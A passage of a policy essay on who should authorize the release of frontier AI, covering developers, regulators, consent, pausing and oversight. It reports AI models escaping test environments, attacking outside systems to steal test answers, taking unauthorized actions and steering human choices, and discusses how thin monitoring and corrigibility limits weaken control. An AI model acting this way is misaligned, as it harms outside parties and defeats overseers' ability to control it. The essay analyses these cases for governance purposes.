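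Unequal stakes are harder to deal with. Suppose a release would save a thousand patients and hardly matter to a million other voters. Goodin argues that including the million does no harm, because people with nothing at stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. But a million random votes typically leave a gap of about a thousand between the two sides, so the patients would lose about one referendum in six even if they all voted the same way. Lagerspetz adds that real voters with nothing at stake vote on prejudice or on mistaken ideas about their own interests, rather than at random.

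But the principle does not require a world referendum. In a chapter for Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin explains that it settles only who should vote on matters that are put to a vote. It does not settle which matters those are or how the votes should be counted. Fung and Gray list weaker forms of influence, such as a right to speak before the decision or a duty on the decision-maker to examine the effects on outsiders. They also mention giving people influence in proportion to how strongly the decision affects them, which would give the thousand patients more weight. A citizens' assembly drawn by lot could represent those affected without asking all of them.

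Future people can't vote or choose a representative. Lagerspetz concludes that the all-affected principle does not cover them, and that appointing someone to speak for them may improve decisions but does not let them take part. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, denies that present choices can affect people who live several generations from now. One argument for such a view is that a large decision changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, so later generations can't complain that they would otherwise have been better off. Still, a body that ignored the distant future would decide poorly about a technology that might leave no future people. This is a reason to require whoever decides to consider future people's interests, but it does not help determine who should decide.

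### Consent to a grave risk

Some critics of advanced AI go beyond asking for a say and argue that building superintelligence without humanity's consent is an impermissible imposition. Rost (whose own argument comes up below) cites Anthony Aguirre, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for this view. Medicine has a similar principle, under which a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation is very likely to succeed.

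*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an imaginary society that applies this idea literally. A general AI system there may propose actions for a human to approve, or act alone in contained settings, but it may not do anything that affects a person who has not agreed in advance. It may not even post on social media without a human involved. Such a rule could work for individual actions, because the system can ask the people concerned, but not for the release of a system whose effects reach everyone. If each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about one in 3,000.

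A universal veto therefore amounts to a permanent ban, and a ban also harms people who did not consent to it. A rule that nobody may face a grave loss without agreeing to it would forbid both releasing a system and refusing to release it, if each exposes someone to such a loss.

Defenders of the veto can reply that imposing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one. If a patient dies of cancer while a system that might have helped her sits unused, nobody imposed the risk of cancer on her. This is a good reason to count imposed deaths more heavily, but it does not support an absolute veto, because a government that forbids a willing developer to treat a willing patient is blocking treatment rather than just failing to provide it.

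Brennan's principle is a more workable standard because it prohibits only undue risk, rather than all risk imposed without consent. People accept that strangers drive past their homes because the danger is small, the rules apply to everyone, and everyone benefits from the roads. Exposing the whole world to a risk of extinction is much harder to justify, and the more severe and irreversible the possible harm, the broader the agreement a developer should need.

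### What delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues for counting the losses from delay. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone now alive will die and a superintelligent system might cure diseases or slow aging. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that under many assumptions the best plan is to move fast and then pause briefly before full deployment.

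Simple arithmetic shows how such a result is possible. Let L be the number of years a person can expect to live without the system, M the number if deployment goes well, and p the chance that deployment kills everyone at once. Deployment raises that person's life expectancy if

(1 − p) × M > L, or equivalently p < 1 − L/M.

For someone with 40 years left who would gain another 40, deployment is worthwhile up to a 50 percent risk of death. If success meant 1,400 years of life, the limit would be 97 percent. The limit depends heavily on how long people would live if deployment succeeded, which nobody knows.

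The calculation also counts only people who already exist. Bostrom told a critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, but sees it as one part of a more plausible view. The surgery comparison also omits the patient's consent, which is what makes surgery acceptable. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, writes that he is 58, fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65, and finds the case for speeding up abhorrent. Following Bostrom's model would subject him to the operation anyway, along with everyone else.

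Delay would still lead to deaths on more modest assumptions. Suppose a system would bring forward by one year a cure for a disease that kills 500,000 people annually. Holding the system back for that year would lead to 500,000 deaths. If deploying it without delay risks a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes, on average, only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 16,000. If the system could somehow prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the delay would have to cut that chance by more than about one in 130.

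Whether a delay reduces risk depends on when it happens and what people do during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause during a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities. Developers learn about safety during the pause, but the AI systems they already have remain dangerous. A one-month pause at the start lowers cumulative hazard, the model's running total of risk, by 0.117, which would multiply the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1.12. Later pauses help less, and a pause after month 15.9 does more harm than good. If developers shift their research computing power to safety work during the pause, they learn about twice as fast, and an early one-month pause lowers the hazard by 0.255. The figures depend on the scenario, but the mechanism is plausible. A body that refuses permission should therefore say what it expects people to learn during the delay.

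Experts can estimate most of these quantities better than the public. But deciding how many expected deaths from disease to accept in order to avoid a small chance of extinction is the same kind of decision as choosing between Dahl's two nuclear strategies.

### A system that authorizes its own release

Suppose a developer builds an AI system that predicts the effects of AI, including the effects of its own release, better than any human expert. It also handles hard moral cases better than any panel of philosophers. The developer asks the system whether it should be released, and the system recommends release. If those who know best should decide, that recommendation should be final.

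Most defenders of guardianship would reject this conclusion, so they have to give up one of the premises. Dahl's doubts about human experts don't help them much, because this system is neither a narrow specialist nor morally untrained. Any real system could be refused on the grounds that it has an interest in the outcome and may be lying. That objection doesn't apply if the system is honest, but most people would still hesitate.

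Rost (2026) explains why in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. He considers a superintelligent system with a limited role in government, and assumes that it at least tries to do its job. Humans must renew the role periodically and can in principle suspend or dissolve it. Rost tests this arrangement against six requirements that people usually apply to unelected bodies such as central banks.

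| Requirement | Why a superintelligent authority strains it | Rost's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens cannot follow its reasons | Needs new political theory |
| Non-domination | It could interfere with people at will, even if it never does | Needs new political theory |
| Limited scope | Its good results tempt governments to hand over more decisions | Better institutions might help |
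| Resilience | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions might help |
| Accountability | Overseers cannot judge its explanations or its performance | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | It could defeat the controls it is supposed to accept | Depends on technical progress |

Rost traces the worst failures to the loss of what he calls cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators with their own economists can question its officials, see whether inflation is on target and eventually replace its leaders. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. With a superintelligent authority they all weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge its actions. Better tools for inspecting AI systems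 would help if the authority's reasoning were merely hidden, but not if humans could not follow it even with full access.

A good track record does not solve the problem either. On Raz's service conception of authority, people may have reason to follow an authority whose reasoning they cannot reconstruct, but Rost argues they must still be able to check its results. A superintelligent system could change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It might also be the only one able to judge whether the measures of its success were sound.

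Rost considers the objection that his test is circular because he takes its requirements from democratic theory and then finds that a nondemocratic authority fails them. He answers that the same requirements give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability and algorithmic sentencing doing badly on legitimacy. This shows that the test can distinguish between human institutions. It will not persuade someone who cares only about outcomes, though that person still needs a way to know whether the outcomes are good.

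Rost's analysis implies that the system might well satisfy the premise about rare knowledge, which Dahl thought no human could satisfy. But the premise that those who know best should decide fails. Rost considers a continuing role in government, whereas here the system makes a single decision, though people might be unable to reverse it.

The thought experiment does not discredit human experts in the same way, since other people can usually check their work and dismiss them. But it raises a problem for officials who would use a superintelligent system only as an adviser. Rost discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that predicts reoffending but did not let it determine the sentence. This arrangement works because a judge can form an independent view of the defendant. An official who cannot form an independent view of an AI system's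 advice would have no basis for rejecting it, so the system would in effect be authorizing its own deployment.

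## The case for leaving the decision with the developer

Developers already decide when to deploy their own systems. The case for leaving the decision with them is that the developer owns the system and is free to publish it, knows it better than anyone else, can act fastest when something goes wrong, and has to pay for any harm. If all four premises hold, any other body making the decision would be slower and less informed, and would have less to lose from a mistake.

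### Ownership and the freedom to publish

Developers can argue that owners may normally use and sell their property without permission. Those that publish code or weights can also appeal to freedom of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

But owning something doesn't give anyone the right to endanger other people with it. An airline may not fly its own plane without a certificate of airworthiness, and a drug company may not sell a medicine it invented until a regulator approves it. The court in *Junger* also said that judges should consider what code can do when they assess the government's reasons for restricting it. The case for protecting weights as speech is weaker than the case for protecting source code, since hardly anyone can read ideas in weights.

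A defender of the free speech argument can reply that the government should have to prove a publication dangerous before stopping it, rather than making the publisher prove it safe. That rule is sensible for ordinary software but works badly for a system that might escape control, because the government might not have proof until the disaster happens. The free speech argument also doesn't apply to internal use, where the developer publishes nothing.

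### Knowledge of the system

Wang gives the best version of the second premise. Developers know how they trained a model, how its abilities grow with scale and which warning signs to look for, so they are likely to see a danger first. Wang objects that leaving the decision with developers leads to "authority without consequence", because they understand the model but not the circumstances in which others use it, and others bear much of the harm if it fails.

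Developers' knowledge of their own systems also has gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

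Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems during security tests. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. In August, the company came across the fourth, which dated from January, while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as severe.

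The developer's defenders can rightly answer that an outsider would have found even less, since Anthropic held the transcripts. But a government could require a developer to hand over its transcripts or let examiners in. The developer's greater knowledge of its model is therefore a reason to make it inform whoever decides. It doesn't show that the developer should decide, especially since knowing a model well doesn't settle how much risk other people should bear.

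### Speed of response

A developer can stop a system on its own servers before a regulator knows anything is wrong. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the testing organization Apollo Research, describes an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later. The agent ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, but no outside agency could have detected the behavior and begun a review within 18 minutes.

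This is a strong reason to let developers stop a system without asking permission. Another body can still decide whether the system may be deployed, just as an airline can ground a plane at once while a regulator decides whether that type of plane may fly. Defenders of developer control might worry that a developer would then need approval to repair a flaw in a system already in use. A law could avoid this by exempting changes that only tighten safeguards.

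### Liability for harm

If developers have to pay for the harm they cause, they have a financial reason to prevent it. This works as long as they can pay. Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, so the expected damage is $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. In general, the company's expected loss is

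p × min(H, V),

where p is the chance of disaster, H the damage and V the value of the company, while the expected damage to everyone is p × H. The two are equal for ordinary accidents and diverge once H is greater than V. After a catastrophe that killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue.

Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer has $10 trillion. A better reply is that developers also receive only part of the benefits. If a system helps to cure a disease, most of the gain goes to patients, so a developer that paid for all the harm would hold back systems too often. This is a good argument against unlimited liability for everyday mistakes, but it doesn't make liability an adequate safeguard against a catastrophe that causes more damage than the company could pay for.

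### How three developers decide

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, the company's experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. After colleagues comment, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to allow deployment. They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors.

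The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report only if "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' systems already pose, plays a major part in the decision to proceed. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, but in ordinary cases the policy gives the trust no veto.

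Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model. If it concludes that a model in internal use is significantly riskier than those it has publicly analyzed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so the public may learn of the risk after deployment has begun. Employees can learn sooner. At least 200 of them receive the full report, and they can report breaches of the policy anonymously. That makes it harder for executives to hide a bad decision, though employees can't overturn it.

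OpenAI's board has a clearer power to intervene. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. Since September 2024, a safety committee of the board has had the authority to delay a release. The framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

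The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework call for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, when a model reaches a critical level of capability. Internal governance councils judge whether the argument is adequate.

All three companies have people whose job is to object, and the OpenAI committee can delay a launch. But at each company, the final decision rests with people who work for it or owe duties to it.

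### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that promise in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

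The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model, or will have one soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The other is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case it must match or exceed their precautions. Neither commitment applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. A later revision confirmed that Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks it should, but that leaves the choice to its managers.

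In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports that many outsiders consider the change a broken commitment and that some of them conclude developers' safety promises are worthless. That conclusion goes too far, because the companies did pause some training a few months later. California's SB 53 would not have prevented the change, since it lets developers rewrite their frameworks.

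Anthropic may well be right that a careful developer stopping alone might leave the world no safer. If so, a developer's promise to hold back is least reliable when it matters most, and the remedy is a decision that binds all developers at once. Anthropic reaches much the same conclusion in the policy itself, that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether each frontier developer's safety arguments are adequate.

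### The pauses of summer 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. No court or regulator ordered either pause, and both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, so the pauses are evidence that developers will accept some cost for safety.

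Both companies also added controls. OpenAI introduced monitoring tools that alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pause it if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

Still, the companies stopped only after their systems had attacked outsiders, and they alone decided when it was safe to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI's framework should have provided some predictability, because the company has pledged to pause development at its highest risk level, "critical", until it has better controls. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have crossed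 that threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did when Nolan wrote about the attack in late July. Such a pledge is hard to rely on if the company that made it also decides whether it has reached the threshold.

### What outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has examined Anthropic's risk assessments several times. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low as of July. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend.) But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"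 and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If limited capabilities are keeping the risk low, the finding will stop holding as the models improve.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

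METR has disagreed with Anthropic more sharply about AI that automates research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

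By then METR had much better access. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, describes an arrangement that gives METR's researchers access to internal systems similar to an employee's. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That's a legitimate concern, but without the evidence readers can't check METR's conclusions. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was also dropped partway through the assessment.

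Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the comparison fails because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the industry and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses the social ties, and its willingness to publish unwelcome findings suggests that it is more independent than Gyges allows. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access and doesn't need METR's approval to release anything.

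### Decisions passing to AI agents

Even if developers should decide, it matters who within the company does so. Pistillo and colleagues call the gradual transfer of AI research from people to AI agents a "handoff". They divide the handoff into three parts, which are doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Agents now do most of the work. Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February 2026. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the task from a general request, while people supervise and approve the results.

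People also review very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, the total must be between 50 million and 100 million a week, so people read at most one in a million. If a single incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers would need about two years to read them at that rate.

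*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* finds that decisions to deploy remain with senior staff, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, although its summary suggests that these decisions are increasingly passing to agents. The evidence supports the finding rather than the summary. Agents have begun to choose experiments, which is a step toward setting the direction of research, but nothing public shows an agent authorizing a release.

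The staff who authorize a release may depend on AI agents to assess it. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favor, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time. The table of contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a review by Claude of the risk assessment. Having Claude as a second reader is useful, provided that people don't treat its approval as independent evidence about Claude itself.

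Waiting for people also slows the work. Anthropic has found that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time idle until a human responds, so every company in a race has a reason to remove the human. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions, but as of November 2026 it had not said which ones. Pistillo and colleagues propose that developers publish a list of decisions they will never delegate. Developers would also test their managers by mixing flawed proposals in with real ones and counting how many the managers reject. Airport security tests screeners similarly by showing them images of fake weapons. The results would show whether human approval is still an effective check, and a regulator could ask for them without taking over the decision.

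### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful release is more likely with several developers than with one, even if each is careful and well-meaning. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

Suppose five developers have each built a similar system, and releasing it would be harmful, with a value of −1. None of them knows this value, so each estimates it with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer releases the system if its estimate is above zero.

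A developer releases the system only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 16 percent, so each developer holds back with a probability of 84 percent. The probability that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42 percent, so the probability that at least one releases the system is about 58 percent. Because the outcome depends on the developer that makes the most optimistic error, this probability rises with the number of developers, and with ten it would be 82 percent.

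Real developers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because the companies use similar training methods and safety tests, hire from one another and face the same commercial pressure. The table shows what happens as their errors become more alike. The last column assumes that the five developers average their estimates and release the system only if the average is above zero.

| Correlation between developers' errors | Chance that at least one releases the harmful system | Chance of release if they average their estimates |
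|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 58% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 14% |
| 1 (identical) | 16% | 16% |

Shared errors make the unilateralist's curse milder, because five developers who make the same mistake are no more dangerous than one. But they also make consultation less useful. Pooling developers' estimates nearly eliminates the risk of a harmful release when their errors are independent, but hardly improves on a single developer's judgment when the errors are mostly shared. An authorizing body that took advice only from the industry would have the same problem, so it would need some advisers who don't share the industry's assumptions.

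A developer that knows about the curse can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence. If all five waited for an estimate of at least 0.8 instead of zero, the chance of a release in the independent case would fall from 58 to about 17 percent. If only one did so, it would fall to about 52 percent. The smaller drop illustrates Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. A company that waits may also lose customers to one that doesn't.

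In the same model, leaving developers free has an advantage when the system is beneficial, with a value of +1. If the five developers' errors are independent, the chance that all of them wrongly hold it back is about one in 10,000. A single regulator that judged no better than one developer would wrongly refuse it 16 percent of the time. Freedom to release is therefore the better rule when refusing would forgo large benefits and mistakes are easy to reverse, as they often are while a system runs on its developer's servers. The rule is hard to defend when one release could do irreversible harm, because it lets the most optimistic developer decide for everyone.

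### Developers' own calls for a slower pace

Many people at the leading companies now say they can't manage the pace of development on their own. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours.

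The statement's signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow the automation of AI research, if that becomes necessary. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signers say no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but each has a reason to keep going whatever the others do.

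The warnings grew stronger in September. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic over what he saw as a reckless race with OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered that the United States can't pause, "because the Chinese won't pause".

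Critics suspect that the companies are serving their own interests. Warnings about an enormously powerful product can also advertise it, and a general slowdown might protect the companies already ahead. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a related complaint about Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would have overridden much state law.

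The charge of self-interest doesn't apply to everyone. Coxon gave up a job, and many of the signers would probably earn more if their companies kept racing. A company can also sincerely want an industry-wide rule and still refuse to slow down alone. But this doesn't excuse lobbying against mandatory audits, because an audit law would bind rivals too. The companies' record on such laws is better evidence of what they will accept than a statement that doesn't yet require them to do anything.

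The companies have said that competition may prevent them from stopping when they should. This warning can be true even if it is self-serving, and it partly goes against their interest, since a developer that wanted to keep the final say would have reason to insist that it can be trusted to stop.

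## The case for a national regulator that can refuse

A national regulator could hold back every developer in its country at once, which developers say they can't do themselves. It would also have no product of its own to sell. People who want such a body for AI usually have in mind the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps a new drug off the market until the company shows that the drug is safe and works.

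### How approval regulation works

Approval regulation combines compulsory testing with a veto. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define it as a regime in which a firm must test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, is also a leading historian of the FDA. For a new drug, the process runs roughly like this:

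1. The company registers the molecule with the agency before testing it on people.
2. It tests the drug for toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and then for safety and effectiveness in patients. The agency sees the results on about the same schedule as the company.
3. The company submits a dossier of its evidence.
4. The agency approves the drug or refuses it.
5. After an approval, the agency collects reports of side effects. It can seek new warnings or further trials, or take the drug off the market.

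A drug regulator needs the power to refuse approval as well as to require tests, because otherwise a company could sell a drug whatever the tests showed. The tests give the regulator evidence for its decision. Together, these powers change what companies do long before that decision. Carpenter and Ezell argue that firms test more because the regulator sets a higher standard than they would set for themselves. A firm with other products on the way also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust. This would apply to frontier AI developers, who release new models every few months and would soon return to the same examiners.

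The legal default when a regulator does nothing matters a great deal. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Applications then took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept returning the application as incomplete until doctors abroad had linked the drug to birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that applications no longer took effect without the FDA's approval.

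### The regulator's claim to decide

A regulator gets its mandate from a statute, and voters can replace the legislators who wrote it. This gives it a much stronger democratic claim to decide than any developer has. The mandate is weaker if the statute only tells officials to refuse "unacceptable" risks, because that leaves them to make a moral choice that Robert Dahl thought expertise could not settle. A legislature can reduce this problem by setting the tolerable level of risk itself, or at least by requiring the agency to publish a figure and take comments on it.

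A regulator doesn't profit from a release, but it tends to be biased toward refusal. The victims of a bad drug approval are easy to identify, while patients who would have benefited from a refused drug usually never find out, so officials have more to fear from approving too much than too little. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans by more than half. But the public should want some bias toward refusal when a release can't be reversed.

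Courts can make an agency explain its decision, but they usually review whether it was arbitrary, not whether it was correct. Appeals also favor applicants, because a company can sue over a refusal while people who object to an approval often lack standing to sue. In 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously dismissed a challenge to the FDA's rules on an abortion pill because the doctors who brought it had suffered no injury of their own. An AI statute could address this by letting a public body, such as a state attorney general, challenge approvals.

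A regulator can also catch errors that developers miss. In the earlier example of five developers with independent errors, the chance that at least one would release a harmful system was 58 percent. Suppose a regulator no more accurate than one developer makes a single independent estimate that covers all five systems. It would wrongly approve 16 percent of the time, so the chance of a harmful release would fall to about 9 percent (0.58 × 0.16). However, the regulator would sometimes refuse a beneficial system, and it would improve safety less if it relied on the developers' tests and assumptions.

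The most familiar objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that officials rarely know enough to make complicated economic trade-offs. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, takes this seriously, along with the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He says these worries led Anthropic to support only transparency laws at first, and that the risks have since become definite enough to regulate. That seems right for cyberattacks, which examiners can test for, but less clearly so for loss of control.

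### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell think a simple copy of the FDA would be a poor fit for frontier AI. They don't rule out approval regulation, though, and some of the conditions it needs could still develop.

The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because a drug's molecule is the same in the trial and in the pharmacy. An AI model, however, changes when the developer or a customer fine-tunes it or embeds it in new software. A regulator would have to list the changes that require a new application, such as publishing the weights, removing a safeguard or giving the model new tools. Requiring approval for every change would prevent developers from fixing faults quickly, while requiring it for none would soon make the original approval mean little.

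Examiners also know less about what to look for in AI than in drugs. Doctors have measured drug damage to the liver for decades and can estimate how often it occurs and how bad it gets. With AI, examiners may be unable to estimate how likely the known harms are, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial tests of AI to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave well in a test and badly afterward.

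Supporters and opponents of licensing have a major disagreement about how a regulator should respond to this ignorance. Carpenter and Ezell warn that an imagined catastrophe shouldn't by itself trigger the strictest response, since an examiner could then imagine a reason to refuse any system. But an approval regime still needs a rule for who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and in drug regulation the company loses. The same rule would be reasonable for AI if the regulator first said what evidence would satisfy it, because otherwise it could refuse every developer.

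The third problem is that some of the danger comes before sale. Thieves can copy an unreleased model's weights, and the developer can use the model internally, whereas a failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a developer should need approval before a large training run, or even to operate a large data center. American nuclear regulation offers a precedent, because the traditional procedure requires one permit to build a reactor and a separate license to run it. Large training runs use so much computing power that the companies supplying it could help a regulator detect them, at least until training requires much less.

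Even the FDA has trouble making companies keep their promises. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Banks get much closer attention. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. No comparable workforce oversees frontier AI, although there are far fewer firms to watch.

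### The proposals of June 2026

OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation on June 2, 2026, and Anthropic published a rival plan on June 10. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had just released a draft called the Great American AI Act. In July, Obernolte turned part of it into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | FRONTIER Act |
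|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers of models trained with over 10^25 operations that have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion on AI research | Developers of frontier models, with no exact threshold | Models trained with over 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for developers that have over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
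| Outside testing before release | Required | Required, by a federal evaluator | Not required |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, for unacceptable risk in four areas | None for the evaluator | Yes, for "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| State law | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong | Overridden on the same safety risks | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports |

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes the company's plan, and Amodei's essay of the same name argues for it. A qualified outsider would test each covered model for loss of control and for its ability to automate AI research or help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The government could then "block or deter" a dangerous deployment. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Amodei compares the arrangement to the Federal Aviation Administration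 (FAA) and says the government should be able to reverse a release as well as block it.

Anthropic's plan, however, amounts to approval regulation only if Congress chooses "block" over "deter," because the power to block lets the government decide whether a release happens. If the government can only deter a release, it imposes a fine afterward, and a developer may decide that the release is worth the fine. Anthropic also suggests that policymakers could start with a lighter approach and strengthen it as models improve.

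OpenAI writes that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules, but its plan gives them less power than this suggests. Khan (2026) examines the plan provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Developers would have to submit models before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the result.

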